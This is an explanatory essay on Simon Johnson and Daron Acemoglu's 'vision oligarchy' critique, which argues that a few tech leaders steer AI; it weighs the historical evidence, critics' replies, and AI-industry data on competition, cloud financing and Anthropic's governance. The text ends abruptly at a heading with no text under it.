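# Simon Johnson on AI, Big Tech and the "vision oligarchy"

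## Who Simon Johnson is and what he means by a "vision oligarchy"

Simon Johnson is a British-American economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He argues that a handful of technology executives decide what artificial intelligence is for, and that their decisions favour people like themselves and add to their own wealth and power. He and his MIT colleague Daron Acemoglu call this group a "vision oligarchy". They used the term in *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of technology and living standards over a thousand years, near the end of a chapter on who controls technology. Johnson has returned to the idea in interviews since.

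Johnson was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2007–08, as the financial crisis built up, and now holds a chair in entrepreneurship at MIT's Sloan School of Management. In 2024 he shared the Nobel prize in economics with Acemoglu and James Robinson "for studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity", according to the prize citation in MIT Stone Center's *Simon Johnson*. They studied why some former colonies grew rich while others stayed poor, and attributed the difference largely to whether a country's rules on property, work and political power spread opportunity or let a small elite extract the gains.

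The prize was for that work, not for anything Johnson has written about AI, but the earlier research explains how he frames his worry about AI. In June 2025 he told Bruce Edwards, in an interview for the IMF's magazine, that good institutions had made AI possible and that AI might now make those institutions more extractive, with a few people taking all the value, income and power.

### What counts as a vision

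Acemoglu and Johnson use "vision" to mean people's understanding of how to turn knowledge into techniques that solve particular problems. A vision determines what people aim for, which methods they try, which alternatives they ignore and how they weigh the costs.

Their example is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built the first widely used one around 1712, and half a century later James Watt and Matthew Boulton greatly improved it. All three concentrated on the atmospheric engine, in which condensing steam leaves a vacuum and air pressure pushes the piston. Jacob Leupold had described a high-pressure engine in 1720, but the leading inventors passed it over, though it became the standard design in the nineteenth century. Their shared idea of the problem helped them learn from one another but also kept them from the high-pressure engine for decades.

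Johnson's 2025 wording is more commercial. He told Edwards that the bosses of Big Tech (the largest digital companies, chiefly Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple) have a particular outlook, which includes both the uses they see for technology and "where there's money to be made". A vision that includes a view of where the money is becomes hard to tell apart from the ordinary pursuit of profit. Acemoglu and Johnson want to separate the two. In *The Antidemocratic Turn of Technology, and How We Turn It Back*, an extract from the book, they blame the politics of social media partly on the profits from targeted advertising and give the companies' founding vision an "equally important role". The separate role for vision matters because, if profit alone explains what the companies build, executives with different beliefs would build much the same thing, and "vision" would not help explain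 it.

In the book, a vision oligarchy is a "coterie of tech leaders" with similar backgrounds, worldviews, passions and blind spots. Acemoglu and Johnson call it an oligarchy because the group is small, monopolises social power and disregards the harm it does to people without a voice. Its members rely on access to politicians and influence over public opinion rather than force. They share an enthusiasm for automation, surveillance and data collection on a very large scale. In AI, they pursue "machine intelligence", which means building computers that outperform people at given tasks. Acemoglu and Johnson would rather engineers pursue "machine usefulness", which means building computers that extend what people can do.

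The group's membership is less clear. The book does not list members, but it quotes Google's Sundar Pichai, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, LinkedIn's Reid Hoffman and Robin Li of the Chinese search firm Baidu, among others. Bill Gates and Elon Musk have both expressed fears about superintelligent machines, but Acemoglu and Johnson include them because they too expect technology to solve humanity's problems. So a shared outlook seems to define the group, and Johnson's later description of Big Tech bosses as highly educated, "mostly white, and mostly men" roughly fits the people who hold it. The numbers he gives are also rough figures, not counts. He spoke of "one or two or three" men in 2024 and of "1 or 2 or 10 people" in 2025.

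In the 2025 interview he added that there was "nothing ad hominem" in the point, since everybody has a perspective. On this reading, the problem is that so few people decide. Kinder or wiser executives would still see the world from a single perspective, so evidence about any particular billionaire's character is irrelevant. The book's publicity was harsher. MIT Stone Center's *About Power and Progress* warns of major decisions resting with "a few hubristic tech leaders". The later, structural version of the argument is easier to defend and test.

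### Three claims in one phrase

"Vision oligarchy" packs together three claims that can come apart:

1. A few people choose the direction of AI.
2. Their choice favours people like themselves.
3. The result gives them more economic and political power.

A small group of engineers might choose to build tools that mainly benefit other people, such as the tools for home health workers that Acemoglu and Johnson recommend. AI could also favour highly educated people in general without making its designers more powerful. A company might grow powerful because few rivals can afford to train large AI systems, even if its executives had little choice about what to build.

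Showing that a few people choose the direction of AI requires evidence suggesting that other people in the same jobs would have built something else. Showing that a few people run the companies is not enough. The evidence might come from rival companies whose leaders hold different beliefs and therefore build different products, or from workable designs that nobody funded, as with Leupold's engine.

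Acemoglu and Johnson's example from Facebook shows the difficulty. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg and a few other executives and engineers changed the site's algorithm to favour posts by friends and family over news. Almost 2.5 billion users had no say, and according to the book the change spread misinformation. A small group clearly made the decision, but Acemoglu and Johnson also say that the company wanted more engagement and advertising revenue, and another management team with the same incentives might well have done the same. Johnson's figures on AI investment show where the money is spent but very little about how many people direct it. He told Edwards that about 95 percent of the money spent on developing AI was in the United States, 3 percent in Europe and 2 percent elsewhere, excluding China because its spending is unknown.

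Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, rejects this part of the argument outright. In *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, Barthold (2023) complains that the book treats technology leaders as a single bloc. He thinks it overlooks years of hostile press coverage and the many pressure groups already attacking the industry. He adds that two MIT professors with firm views on what AI researchers should work on are also an elite with a vision. The point about the press weakens the book's claim of a "monopoly over agenda setting". It does less to weaken the claim about what companies build, since executives can release a product even after losing the public argument over it. Johnson could simply agree that he and his co-author are an elite, since he says he wants more people in the discussion.

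Testing whether the choice favours people like the choosers requires knowing who gains and who loses, by education, income and occupation. It also requires a comparison with some other way of building AI, because a technology might favour the educated whoever designed it. Johnson's own recent remarks make the claim harder to state. In 2025 he said that Big Tech bosses were intent on improving the abilities of people like themselves, by which he meant the highly educated. But in April 2026 he told Curran (2026), in *AI threatens jobs with dignity, says Nobel-winning economist*, that computer science students now hear "No, thanks" from employers because AI tools code better than they do. Few groups in the labour market are closer to "people like themselves" than these students. The claim holds up better if the people who benefit are owners and senior executives. A headline from the same month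 gives some support to that version. MIT Stone Center's *L'IA va profiter d'abord aux plus gros salaires* (2026) records an interview in the French newspaper Les Echos, and its title means that AI will benefit the highest earners first.

Supporting the claim about growing power requires evidence over time. Profits, market shares, lobbying and political spending would have to rise because of AI, and the companies would have to become harder to check. Size at a single moment shows little, because big companies sometimes fall. In *A Conversation with Simon Johnson about Technology and Prosperity*, Johnson told Nesterak in the summer of 2024 that IBM was the most valuable company on the American stock market in the early 1970s. Hackers then set out to build something more decentralised, but the industry they created also became concentrated. He sees an "irresistible tendency for concentration"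 in digital business but doesn't think any one firm is permanently locked in. On that view, a lasting spread of power across many firms would refute him, but the fall of today's leading AI company would not if another giant took its place.

### Monopoly, oligarchy and vision

A vision oligarchy is easy to confuse with a monopoly, which is control of a market, or with an oligarchy in the usual sense, in which the very rich control a state or at least have a strong hold on it. Each of the three can exist without the others.

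*Power and Progress* uses American baseball in the 1950s and 1960s as an example of market power alone. The number of teams was limited, and newcomers needed a lot of capital to enter. The owners made good money from television while paying their players little. But nobody looked to them for ideas about what technology should do, and they did not run the country.

Russia in the 1990s is an example of an oligarchy of wealth. A group of bankers acquired large stakes in state oil and metals companies and then helped finance Boris Yeltsin's re-election in 1996. They had a considerable hold on the government, but they competed with one another in oil and had no particular influence on the direction of technology.

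Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French promoter of the Suez Canal, comes nearest to power over a vision alone. At a congress in Paris in 1879 he pressed for a canal through Panama at sea level, without locks, against American delegates who preferred Nicaragua. He went on to persuade thousands of investors and engineers. There was no Panama canal yet, so there was no market in it to monopolise, and Lesseps governed nothing. More than twenty thousand people died in the attempt. (He was one man with a following, so "oligarchy" stretches a little.)

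Commentators disagree about whether today's technology leaders are also oligarchs in the usual sense. A commentary in Fortune (2022) argued that they are not, because they show no collective interest in ruling directly and little ability to do so. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, the legal scholar Julie Cohen (2025) argues that they are. She defines oligarchy as extreme wealth that its holders use to obtain and protect lasting personal advantage. She says the men who dominate the largest platform companies have shaped technology to match their personal beliefs and now wield political power as well, which amounts to holding both the vision and the wealth. Johnson hedged when Edwards asked him in 2025 whether a Big Tech oligarchy was a real concern. "Perhaps not oligarchy in the traditional sense," he answered, explaining that he meant control over the vision of what technology "can and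 should be".

### How Johnson has put the claim since 2023

In 2023 Johnson and Acemoglu made the argument together. Their book came out in May, followed in June by a New York Times op-ed that turned from the outlook of technology leaders to the companies themselves and named Microsoft and Alphabet as "Big AI". In July they spoke to Vox about technological literacy. According to MIT Stone Center's summary of the interview, *What 1000 years of history can teach us* (2023), such literacy would spare people from having to hand their power to experts and chief executives. Johnson sometimes spoke for himself, as in MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023), where he said that "there's nothing inherent in technology" and that "it's within our control".

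The interviews from 2024 onward are with Johnson alone, so the views in them should not automatically be attributed to Acemoglu. In the bluntest, an AFP interview in October 2024, just after the Nobel announcement, Johnson said AI is "mostly beneficial for the big tech companies" (Le Moel, 2024, *Are tech billionaires hijacking our future?*). He asked whether a small number of men should have so much power and warned the public against letting them dominate what gets developed. "You will get their vision of the future," he said, adding that they would build it for their own wealth. He also discussed a tax on digital advertising, which he specified was a joint proposal with Acemoglu.

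Eight months later, in the IMF interview, Johnson turned the same argument into a plea for "a broader conversation". He still used "we" when naming the term ("what we call the 'vision oligarchy'"). He also drew on his own time at the IMF to make a comparison with the deference that bankers enjoyed before 2008.

His clearest remarks of 2026 on who controls AI are in his April interview with Curran for Bloomberg. Asked what institutions were forming around AI, Johnson pointed to "a lot of concentration of wealth and power" and to people in the industry who do not want constraints. He compared this to the Gilded Age in the late nineteenth-century United States, when industrial magnates had enormous fortunes and great political influence. He expected a struggle over democratic control. He came closer to describing an oligarchy in the traditional sense than he was willing to in 2025, though he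 said he did not want "to paint everyone with the same brush".

He also talked about a different kind of control, that of employers over workers. He thinks firms often adopt AI because it increases this control, even where productivity hardly grows. Employers could have this power even in an economy with hundreds of competing AI developers.

Since then, Johnson has focused more on jobs. According to MIT Sloan's (2026) summary of his June 2026 interview with the Financial Times, he worries that too many companies see AI as a means of replacing workers, with the young most exposed. In Hong Kong in July, he told Wong (2026), in *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China's 'over-automation' problem*, that AI would probably replace many people in the middle of organisations who do fairly routine work, including white-collar workers at the start of their careers. These forecasts concern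 who loses from AI and don't address who chose its direction.

His sense of the time available has changed more than his argument. In the summer of 2024 he told Nesterak that society was not about to experience a sudden acceleration, though he reserved the right to change his mind. By April 2026 he was contrasting AI with electricity, which took about 35 years to have its full effect on the economy because owners had to build new factories. AI spreads over existing networks, he said, and "this is not a 35-year thing". He still thought the talk of a productivity boom was exaggerated. But he no longer saw much room to wait and repair the damage afterwards, because of what had happened with social media. By the time people wanted to fix it, the companies had changed everyone's habits and were putting money into politics.

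## The argument from theory and history

Johnson and Acemoglu expect control over technology to stay with a few people because of a feedback loop. Successful people get a hearing, which lets them influence what engineers build, and the results make them more successful. They write that persuasion power, the ability to win people over without force, "generates strong self-reinforcing dynamics". The political scientist Henry Farrell calls this passage crucial in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (2024).

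### How success turns into influence

The loop starts with status. People tend to imitate those who look successful and to take their opinions seriously. Farrell says he has often watched people in Silicon Valley fawn over plainly bad ideas from founders and star investors. Money adds to the effect, because it pays for publicity and lobbying and sometimes buys politicians and journalists outright. Contacts matter too. Acemoglu and Johnson give the example of Wall Street, whose bankers had friends and former colleagues among the officials who decided what government should discuss.

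Political rules also affect who gets heard. A president or a king can often set the agenda directly, while people without a vote or an organisation may never take part in the discussion. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that status is only part of the explanation, because a simple idea with a good story behind it spreads more easily and luck plays a large part.

All this could be true of preachers or newspaper columnists, but technology adds something, in their view, because it changes who earns what. If people who are listened to persuade investors, officials and engineers to pursue one kind of machine, its sponsors grow richer and more prestigious, which gives them an advantage in the next argument. Farrell compares this to a pattern that most economists now accept, in which an early lead for one technology grows until its rivals are shut out. The loop is supposed to run only until some opposing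 force is strong enough to interrupt it.

### Why the kind of machine matters

In their New York Times op-ed *Big Tech is bad. Big AI will be worse*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) use supermarket self-checkout to show how a technology can shift power. They write that the kiosks do little for the productivity of the remaining staff and annoy many customers, but they let managers fire people and give management more power.

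Suppose, for example, that a shop has ten cashiers who each serve 30 customers an hour, or 300 in all. The owner installs kiosks that handle half the customers and dismisses five cashiers. The shop still serves 300 customers an hour, so the number per cashier has doubled to 60, but no cashier works any faster. Hiring one more would add at most 30 customers an hour, as before, and none if the kiosks could take them. This added output, which economists call the marginal product of labour, limits what an employer will pay for another worker, and it hasn't risen. The five remaining cashiers have also lost bargaining power, because the owner can buy more kiosks if they ask for more money.

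Now suppose the owner buys a better scanner instead, and each cashier can serve 45 customers an hour. If there are enough customers, an extra cashier is worth 50% more to the shop, and rival shops have a reason to bid up wages. Acemoglu and Johnson call the belief that better machines automatically raise pay the "productivity bandwagon". They think better machines raise pay only when they increase what an extra worker adds and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share.

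Surveillance can shift power without replacing workers. Acemoglu and Johnson open their book with the panopticon, a circular building in which a few unseen supervisors could watch everyone. Jeremy Bentham proposed it as a prison in 1791, but his brother Samuel had first thought of it as a factory. Closer watching would make people work harder without higher wages.

The managers who gain power in the checkout example run supermarkets, and few of them belong to any circle of technology leaders, so the example alone does not explain the power of the vision oligarchy. Acemoglu and Johnson connect workers to Big Tech near the end of the op-ed, where they write that technology that empowers workers would "strengthen social forces that can stand up to big tech companies". On this argument, harm to workers helps technology leaders indirectly, by weakening people who might oppose them. This is plausible,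 but the checkout example provides no evidence for it.

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Book review*, doubts that anyone can sort machines into those that help workers and those that hurt them. The telegraph put message couriers out of work and created jobs for operators, and he sees no evidence for Acemoglu and Johnson's view that the new jobs mattered more. His best case is textile machinery. Acemoglu and Johnson say that the early British factories failed to raise workers' incomes for almost a hundred years. But Chinese garment workers' wages soared while they used later versions of the same machines, and incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990 because of the same industry.

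Acemoglu and Johnson can answer that bargaining power and wider economic conditions differed, and that they never said machines alone determine who gains. But the more these factors explain who gains, the less the inventors' choice of machine, and therefore their vision, matters.

### Lesseps, the scribes and Marx

Ferdinand de Lesseps is the book's main example of someone whose past success made others listen to him. He had persuaded French investors and Egyptian rulers to back a canal at Suez, and the canal succeeded. He took the same outlook to Panama. Acemoglu and Johnson describe it as faith that technology would overcome any obstacle, faith that private investors would pay, and indifference to people outside Europe. At Suez, the Egyptian state had forced labourers to dig.

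According to the blog The Roots of Progress, the Suez Canal was a big trench through the desert, without locks, and Lesseps, a diplomat rather than an engineer, insisted on the same design at Panama. He refused to admit the difficulties long after others could see them, and his investors lost their fortunes.

Smith objects that the Panama Canal has made Panamanians much richer than their Central American neighbours, and that Acemoglu and Johnson ignore this when they call the project a colossal failure. But the canal that enriched Panama is the one the Americans opened in 1914, which has the locks Lesseps rejected. The case still shows a famous man raising money for a bad design because his earlier one had succeeded. It doesn't show power reinforcing itself, though, because Lesseps's project ruined the sponsors it was supposed to enrich.

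The op-ed's history of information covers a much longer period. In ancient Mesopotamia most scribes were the sons of elite families, because education was expensive. Clergy and nobles in medieval Europe were likelier to read than ordinary people and used the advantage to shore up their position. Later, the people who decided what newspapers printed and what radio and television broadcast were, in Acemoglu and Johnson's words, "hugely powerful". Then more sources became available, and facts from abroad helped to end Soviet control of Eastern Europe. The internet made it cheaper still to publish an opinion, until Facebook and a few others came to control the channels. Acemoglu and Johnson feared that AI would go further by giving people one supposedly definitive answer with no easy way to check the sources. (That last detail has dated, since leading chatbots can now search the web and link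 to what they find.)

From this they conclude that when a few people control information, "the result is political and economic oppression". Their own examples don't support such a strong claim. The scribes came from families that were already powerful, so literacy may have been as much a result of power as a cause. Broadcasting fits the claim even less well. A small number of companies and state bodies ran radio and television in the three decades after the Second World War, which Acemoglu and Johnson describe elsewhere as the West's most spectacular period of growth, with gains that most groups shared. A few people can evidently control the news without the economy becoming oppressive, if other institutions are strong enough. The history does support a more modest claim, that elites who control information use that control to protect themselves.

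In the op-ed, Acemoglu and Johnson treat Karl Marx as a forecaster who was wrong but might yet be right. He expected capitalism to produce monopoly, and the monopolists to use their wealth to run the political system and keep workers poor. They say the nineteenth century turned out otherwise because new industries appeared faster than he expected and new firms disrupted the old ones. Workers also formed unions and won political representation, and governments learned to regulate. Acemoglu and Johnson call this kind of organised opposition "countervailing power". They think it has since weakened, and that entering generative AI takes even more money than entering textiles or steel did.

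In the book they add a reason why industrial power produced its own opposition. The radical writer John Thelwall, who lived through the early factory age, noticed that gathering workers under one roof made it easier for them to talk and organise. He called every large workshop "a sort of political society". A technology that empties workplaces would not have this effect.

Marx's failure shows that the loop can be stopped, which is encouraging for reformers but makes the theory harder to test. Either outcome fits the theory, since the loop explains why a dominant group keeps its power and strong enough countervailing forces explain why it loses it. To make a real prediction, Acemoglu and Johnson would have to say beforehand how strong the opposition must be. One of their explanations, that new firms displaced old ones through ordinary competition, also doesn't depend on politics.

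### Johnson's precedent: Wall Street before 2008

Johnson had described something like this loop long before he wrote about AI. In "The Quiet Coup", a 2009 essay in The Atlantic, he argued that the American financial industry had in effect captured the government, partly because officials had come to believe that what was good for Wall Street was good for the country. He and James Kwak developed the argument in *13 Bankers* (2010), a book about the political power of the largest banks.

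Banking before 2008 is a closer precedent for AI than canals or scribes. Bankers were rich and admired, and their business was hard for outsiders to follow, so officials who wanted to understand it often had to ask the people who profited from it. People also moved between the banks and the government. The same could happen wherever the best-informed experts on a technology work for the companies selling it.

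The vision oligarchy also differs from Wall Street in two ways. A large bank's failure could threaten the whole economy, so governments had a reason to rescue it whatever they thought of its ideas, whereas an AI company's bankruptcy wouldn't stop people's wages from reaching their accounts. Bankers mostly wanted lighter rules from officials, but the vision oligarchy's supposed power is over what engineers build. Wall Street is therefore good evidence that an industry can persuade its regulators to regulate it less, and weaker evidence that a few people's beliefs can set the course of a technology.

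Deference to AI companies may also be weaker than deference to the banks was. Smith argued in 2024 that warnings about AI were everywhere, and he pointed out that Sam Altman had nearly lost his job as head of OpenAI because of fears about runaway AI. If he is right, Acemoglu and Johnson's description of the age as blindly optimistic about technology was out of date soon after they published it.

### What happened to the judges

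Historical cases can't separate the effect of persuasion from everything else happening at the time. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) came closer by studying American federal judges. From 1976 to 1998, the legal scholar Henry Manne's Law and Economics Center ran a two-week economics course for them. Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the money, and the judges stayed free at a beachside hotel. Milton Friedman was among the lecturers. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

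Judges who sign up for such a course may differ from those who don't, so Ash and colleagues compared only judges who attended at some point. They measured how each judge's decisions changed after the course, relative to colleagues on the same court who had attended earlier or would attend later. The organisers accepted judges in the order they applied and for years had more applicants than places, so the year a judge attended was partly a matter of chance. Courts also assign most cases at random, so it is unlikely that the judges got different kinds of cases after the course. The data covered about 200,000 appeals cases and a million criminal sentences.

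After the course, appeals judges voted against labour and environmental regulators about 16 percentage points more often. Their use of economic language in opinions rose by about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much opinions ordinarily vary). Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison.

To compare the course with other kinds of persuasion, Ash and colleagues used their most cautious estimate for conservative votes in economic cases, an increase of 5 percentage points. Before the course, 46 percent of these votes were conservative, which left 54 percent that could change. Dividing 5 by 54 gives a persuasion rate of about 9 percent. Earlier researchers put the effect of Fox News on Republican voting at 11.6 percent.

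A weakness of the result for regulators is that, in the main analysis, the judges' votes were already shifting in the three years before they attended. The earlier shift disappears in some versions of the analysis, but Ash and colleagues can't rule out that some judges signed up because their views were changing anyway. Their method also can't show how judges who never attended would have reacted.

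Farrell cites the study as evidence that the course also influenced colleagues of the judges who attended. An early draft by Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) did report this, but by the 2024 version, which preceded publication in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2026, they found little evidence of it. The change matters here because ideas passing from one judge to the next would have been the study's closest example of influence that builds on itself.

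The sentencing results suggest that the content of the lectures mattered, as well as the funding that gave the economists two weeks with the judges. For crimes other than drug offences, the chance of prison rose by 8 percentage points. For drug offences, the rise was about half that and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Ash and colleagues connect the gap to lecturers such as Friedman, who wanted drugs legalised.

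None of this concerns technology. A judge deciding whether a regulator overstepped is in a different position from an investor choosing which AI system to fund, and judges' rulings take effect without anyone having to buy them. Ash and colleagues also measured how paying to have ideas heard changes judges' decisions, but not whether those decisions gave the donors more wealth and influence to use next time.

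### Is persuasion a kind of power?

Smith's main theoretical complaint is about how Acemoglu and Johnson define "power". They define it as the ability of a person or group to achieve their objectives, so if two people want the same loaf of bread, power determines who gets it. Smith says this "veers into the tautological". Whoever ends up with the loaf must have had the power, so no outcome could count against the theory. He also can't see why winning an argument belongs in the same category as slavery and feudalism.

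Farrell replies that Smith overlooks how some people are systematically better placed to persuade than others. He offers Smith as an example, since a blogger with a large paid readership will, on average, change more minds than a random commenter. Farrell suggests measuring this influence by counting followers or by identifying who connects groups that otherwise have little contact. His version avoids the tautology because a researcher can measure how well placed each side is before the argument starts and then see whether the better-placed side wins.

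Smith answered in 2026, in *The poverty of anti-tech thought*. He quotes the book's statement that much of persuasion is random and says Farrell's reasoning is still circular: people like Smith's arguments because he has power, and he has power because people like his arguments. But he concedes that the rich can pay to broadcast their ideas more loudly and might use the proceeds to do it again, in a "snowball effect" that society might never escape. He says Acemoglu and Johnson would have had a much stronger argument if they had stopped there. He and Farrell now seem to disagree more about the definition than about whether such a loop is possible.

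In a footnote, Smith sketches a version that evidence could refute, though he doubts it would be very useful. In this version, which fits Lesseps rather well, people build credibility by making good arguments and later use it to get bad ones accepted on trust.

Smith instead argues that Big Tech succeeded because people liked its products. Americans didn't need essays about technological progress to want an iPhone, and he thinks it insults them to attribute that choice to power. His explanation works better than persuasion for goods that people choose for themselves, but less well for the technologies that worry Acemoglu and Johnson most. Managers decide whether a supermarket keeps its cashiers and which software monitors warehouse workers, so an enthusiastic account of automation needs to convince managers rather than shoppers or workers.

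He also writes that popular fear of AI and its data centres is producing a backlash that no amount of industry money will stop. If he is right, wealth and contacts bring less influence than the loop implies, unless Acemoglu and Johnson count the backlash as countervailing power.

### Telling a bad vision from a good one

Acemoglu and Johnson also give no way to tell a destructive vision from a constructive one before the results are in. Lesseps held much the same beliefs at Suez as at Panama, and an investor in 1879 would have seen that his confidence had been justified once already. Every founder has to persuade backers to believe in something that doesn't exist yet, and a rule that stopped all overconfident people would also stop some useful inventions.

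Acemoglu and Johnson's answer is to rely on argument among many people, so that nobody has to identify the bad visions in advance. In passages that Farrell quotes, they describe "cacophonous voices" as perhaps democracy's greatest strength, because a selfish plan is harder to impose when people with other interests can object. They think the benefit comes from people with different perspectives disagreeing and having to answer each other, rather than just from averaging many separate opinions. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes that a like-minded group would miss, but objectors can also block a good idea, and Acemoglu and Johnson don't explain how a democracy would avoid that.

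Letting objectors speak is not enough either. At the Paris congress of 1879, many of the experts doubted that a sea-level canal was practical anywhere in Central America, and there were several calls for a fuller discussion of the alternatives. Lesseps refused to give way, and said the following year that he would have put on his hat and gone home if the committee had chosen a canal with locks. The doubters had no means of stopping him, which helps explain why Acemoglu and Johnson want countervailing power as well as diverse voices.

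## The evidence from the AI industry since 2023

In their June 2023 op-ed, Acemoglu and Johnson made several claims about AI companies that can now be checked. They wrote that Microsoft and Alphabet had taken a large lead and that all their competitors "remain far behind". They attributed this to the large sums that generative AI (which produces text, images or code) requires. They also said that both companies were committed to machine intelligence, that chatbots gave one answer without showing where it came from, and that unions and regulators had become too weak to resist.

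The verdicts below are not Johnson's or Acemoglu's, and either might weigh the evidence differently. The verdicts also cover Johnson's 2025 estimate of where the money for AI is spent, which wasn't in the op-ed.

### Who leads

The op-ed credited Microsoft with ChatGPT, but it came from OpenAI, a separate company that Microsoft had backed with billions of dollars. Counting OpenAI, there were three leading companies in 2023 rather than two.

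By November 2026 the leader was Anthropic, which the op-ed didn't mention. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score. Anthropic's best model scores 65 and ranks first of 74, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second with about 62, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. Microsoft has no model of its own near the top.

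The companies' ranking depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's model first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of its index in October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places overall, but five companies each had a model that came first in at least one of the nine tests. One of the five was Meta, whose chances the op-ed had left open.

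Another was the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat every American model at a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Kimi was also the best "open-weight" model, the kind that anyone can download and run, although its download wasn't yet available. Its overall score was 46, which was 12 points behind the leader. The best models that people could already download scored 32. Under the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model was only 3 points behind the leader. The new version uses different and mostly private tests, so the wider gap doesn't show that Chinese developers had slowed down.

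The claim that two companies lead and everyone else is far behind is no longer true. Johnson's later remark to Nesterak, that digital business tends towards concentration whichever firm leads, fits the evidence better. Three American companies have the highest scores, and a buyer who wants the best model has few suppliers to choose from.

### Chips, cloud and capital

Later evidence supports the claim about deep pockets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each and that he expected the figure to approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A start-up can't pay that from its own sales, so Anthropic and OpenAI went to the companies that own the data centres.

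*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), covers three partnerships. By then Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. The FTC, which enforces competition law, used its legal powers to obtain the companies' contracts and internal documents.

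Much of this money returned to the companies that invested it. Anthropic, for example, had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud services, which is more than Google had invested. Google would get its money back as sales and keep its stake in Anthropic. It still has to buy and run the computers, but its risk is smaller than the headline investment suggests. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

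The cloud companies got more than a financial return. FTC staff found that they received shares of their partners' revenue and access to some of their research, and that at least one had a right to be consulted. At least one developer couldn't release a model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Another cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" to learning how to build leading models itself. As the FTC pointed out when it released the findings, all three cloud companies also develop their own AI, so they supply and finance their competitors.

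The staff report doesn't say that anyone broke the law, and it uses no documents from after September 2024. Two of the commissioners dissented from part of it (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

The sums have since grown much larger. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, according to filings for its stock market listing, Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion. At that pace, the commitments equal roughly eight and a half years of revenue, although the Amazon contract runs until 2036.

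Anthropic also depends on the same companies to reach customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that 48% of its revenue in that half-year came through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. The arrangement has been profitable for Anthropic's investors. Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in a single quarter, according to Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026).

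Chips are another layer, which the op-ed left out. Anthropic leases some of its chips from Broadcom, which has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as interest-bearing notes instead of cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the interest is added to the debt each quarter. Nvidia, the best-known designer of AI chips, was worth $3.6 trillion in November 2026, nearly as much as Microsoft.

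These ties don't make Anthropic a subsidiary. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, and buying from three rival cloud providers gives Anthropic more bargaining power than OpenAI had when Microsoft was its exclusive supplier. Investors have also given Anthropic large funds of its own. On November 19, 2026, it sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering ever and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The op-ed had cited Alphabet's value of $1.6 trillion as a sign of how far ahead that company was.

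The evidence supports the claim about cost. Acemoglu and Johnson were wrong to infer from this that the opportunities would go to Microsoft and Alphabet, at least for the models. Their inference was much closer to the truth for cloud computing, though they should have included Amazon.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also shows who formally controls the new leader. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. A trust generally chooses a majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Most of the cloud companies' shares carry no vote, and the people who bought shares in November can't outvote the founders.

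Johnson's loose figure of "1 or 2 or 10 people" fits Anthropic's seven founders and small trust fairly well. Anthropic's success mainly added another small group with control over AI, though an observer in 2023 might have expected a newcomer to spread control more widely. Unlike at an ordinary company, the law requires Anthropic's directors to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated aim, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The founders wrote that aim, so it is as good an example of a vision as any in *Power and Progress*.

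### The 95 percent figure

Johnson gave Edwards no source for his estimate of the American share of AI spending. The estimate also leaves out China, and including it could lower the American share considerably. If the countries he counted spent $100 in total, with $95 of it in the United States, adding $25 of Chinese spending would lower the American share to 76 percent, and adding $50 instead would lower it to 63 percent.

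Stock market values suggest that China's AI industry is comparatively small. *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (Baker 2026) puts the companies in China's AI index at $1.2 trillion before its recent crash, against well over $25 trillion for all AI-related companies. But share prices reflect the profits investors expect, and a company can spend heavily without raising those expectations. Baker adds that Chinese AI was gaining world market share even as those stocks fell. The 95 percent figure remains unsettled and is best read as a claim about the world excluding China.

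### One answer, no sources

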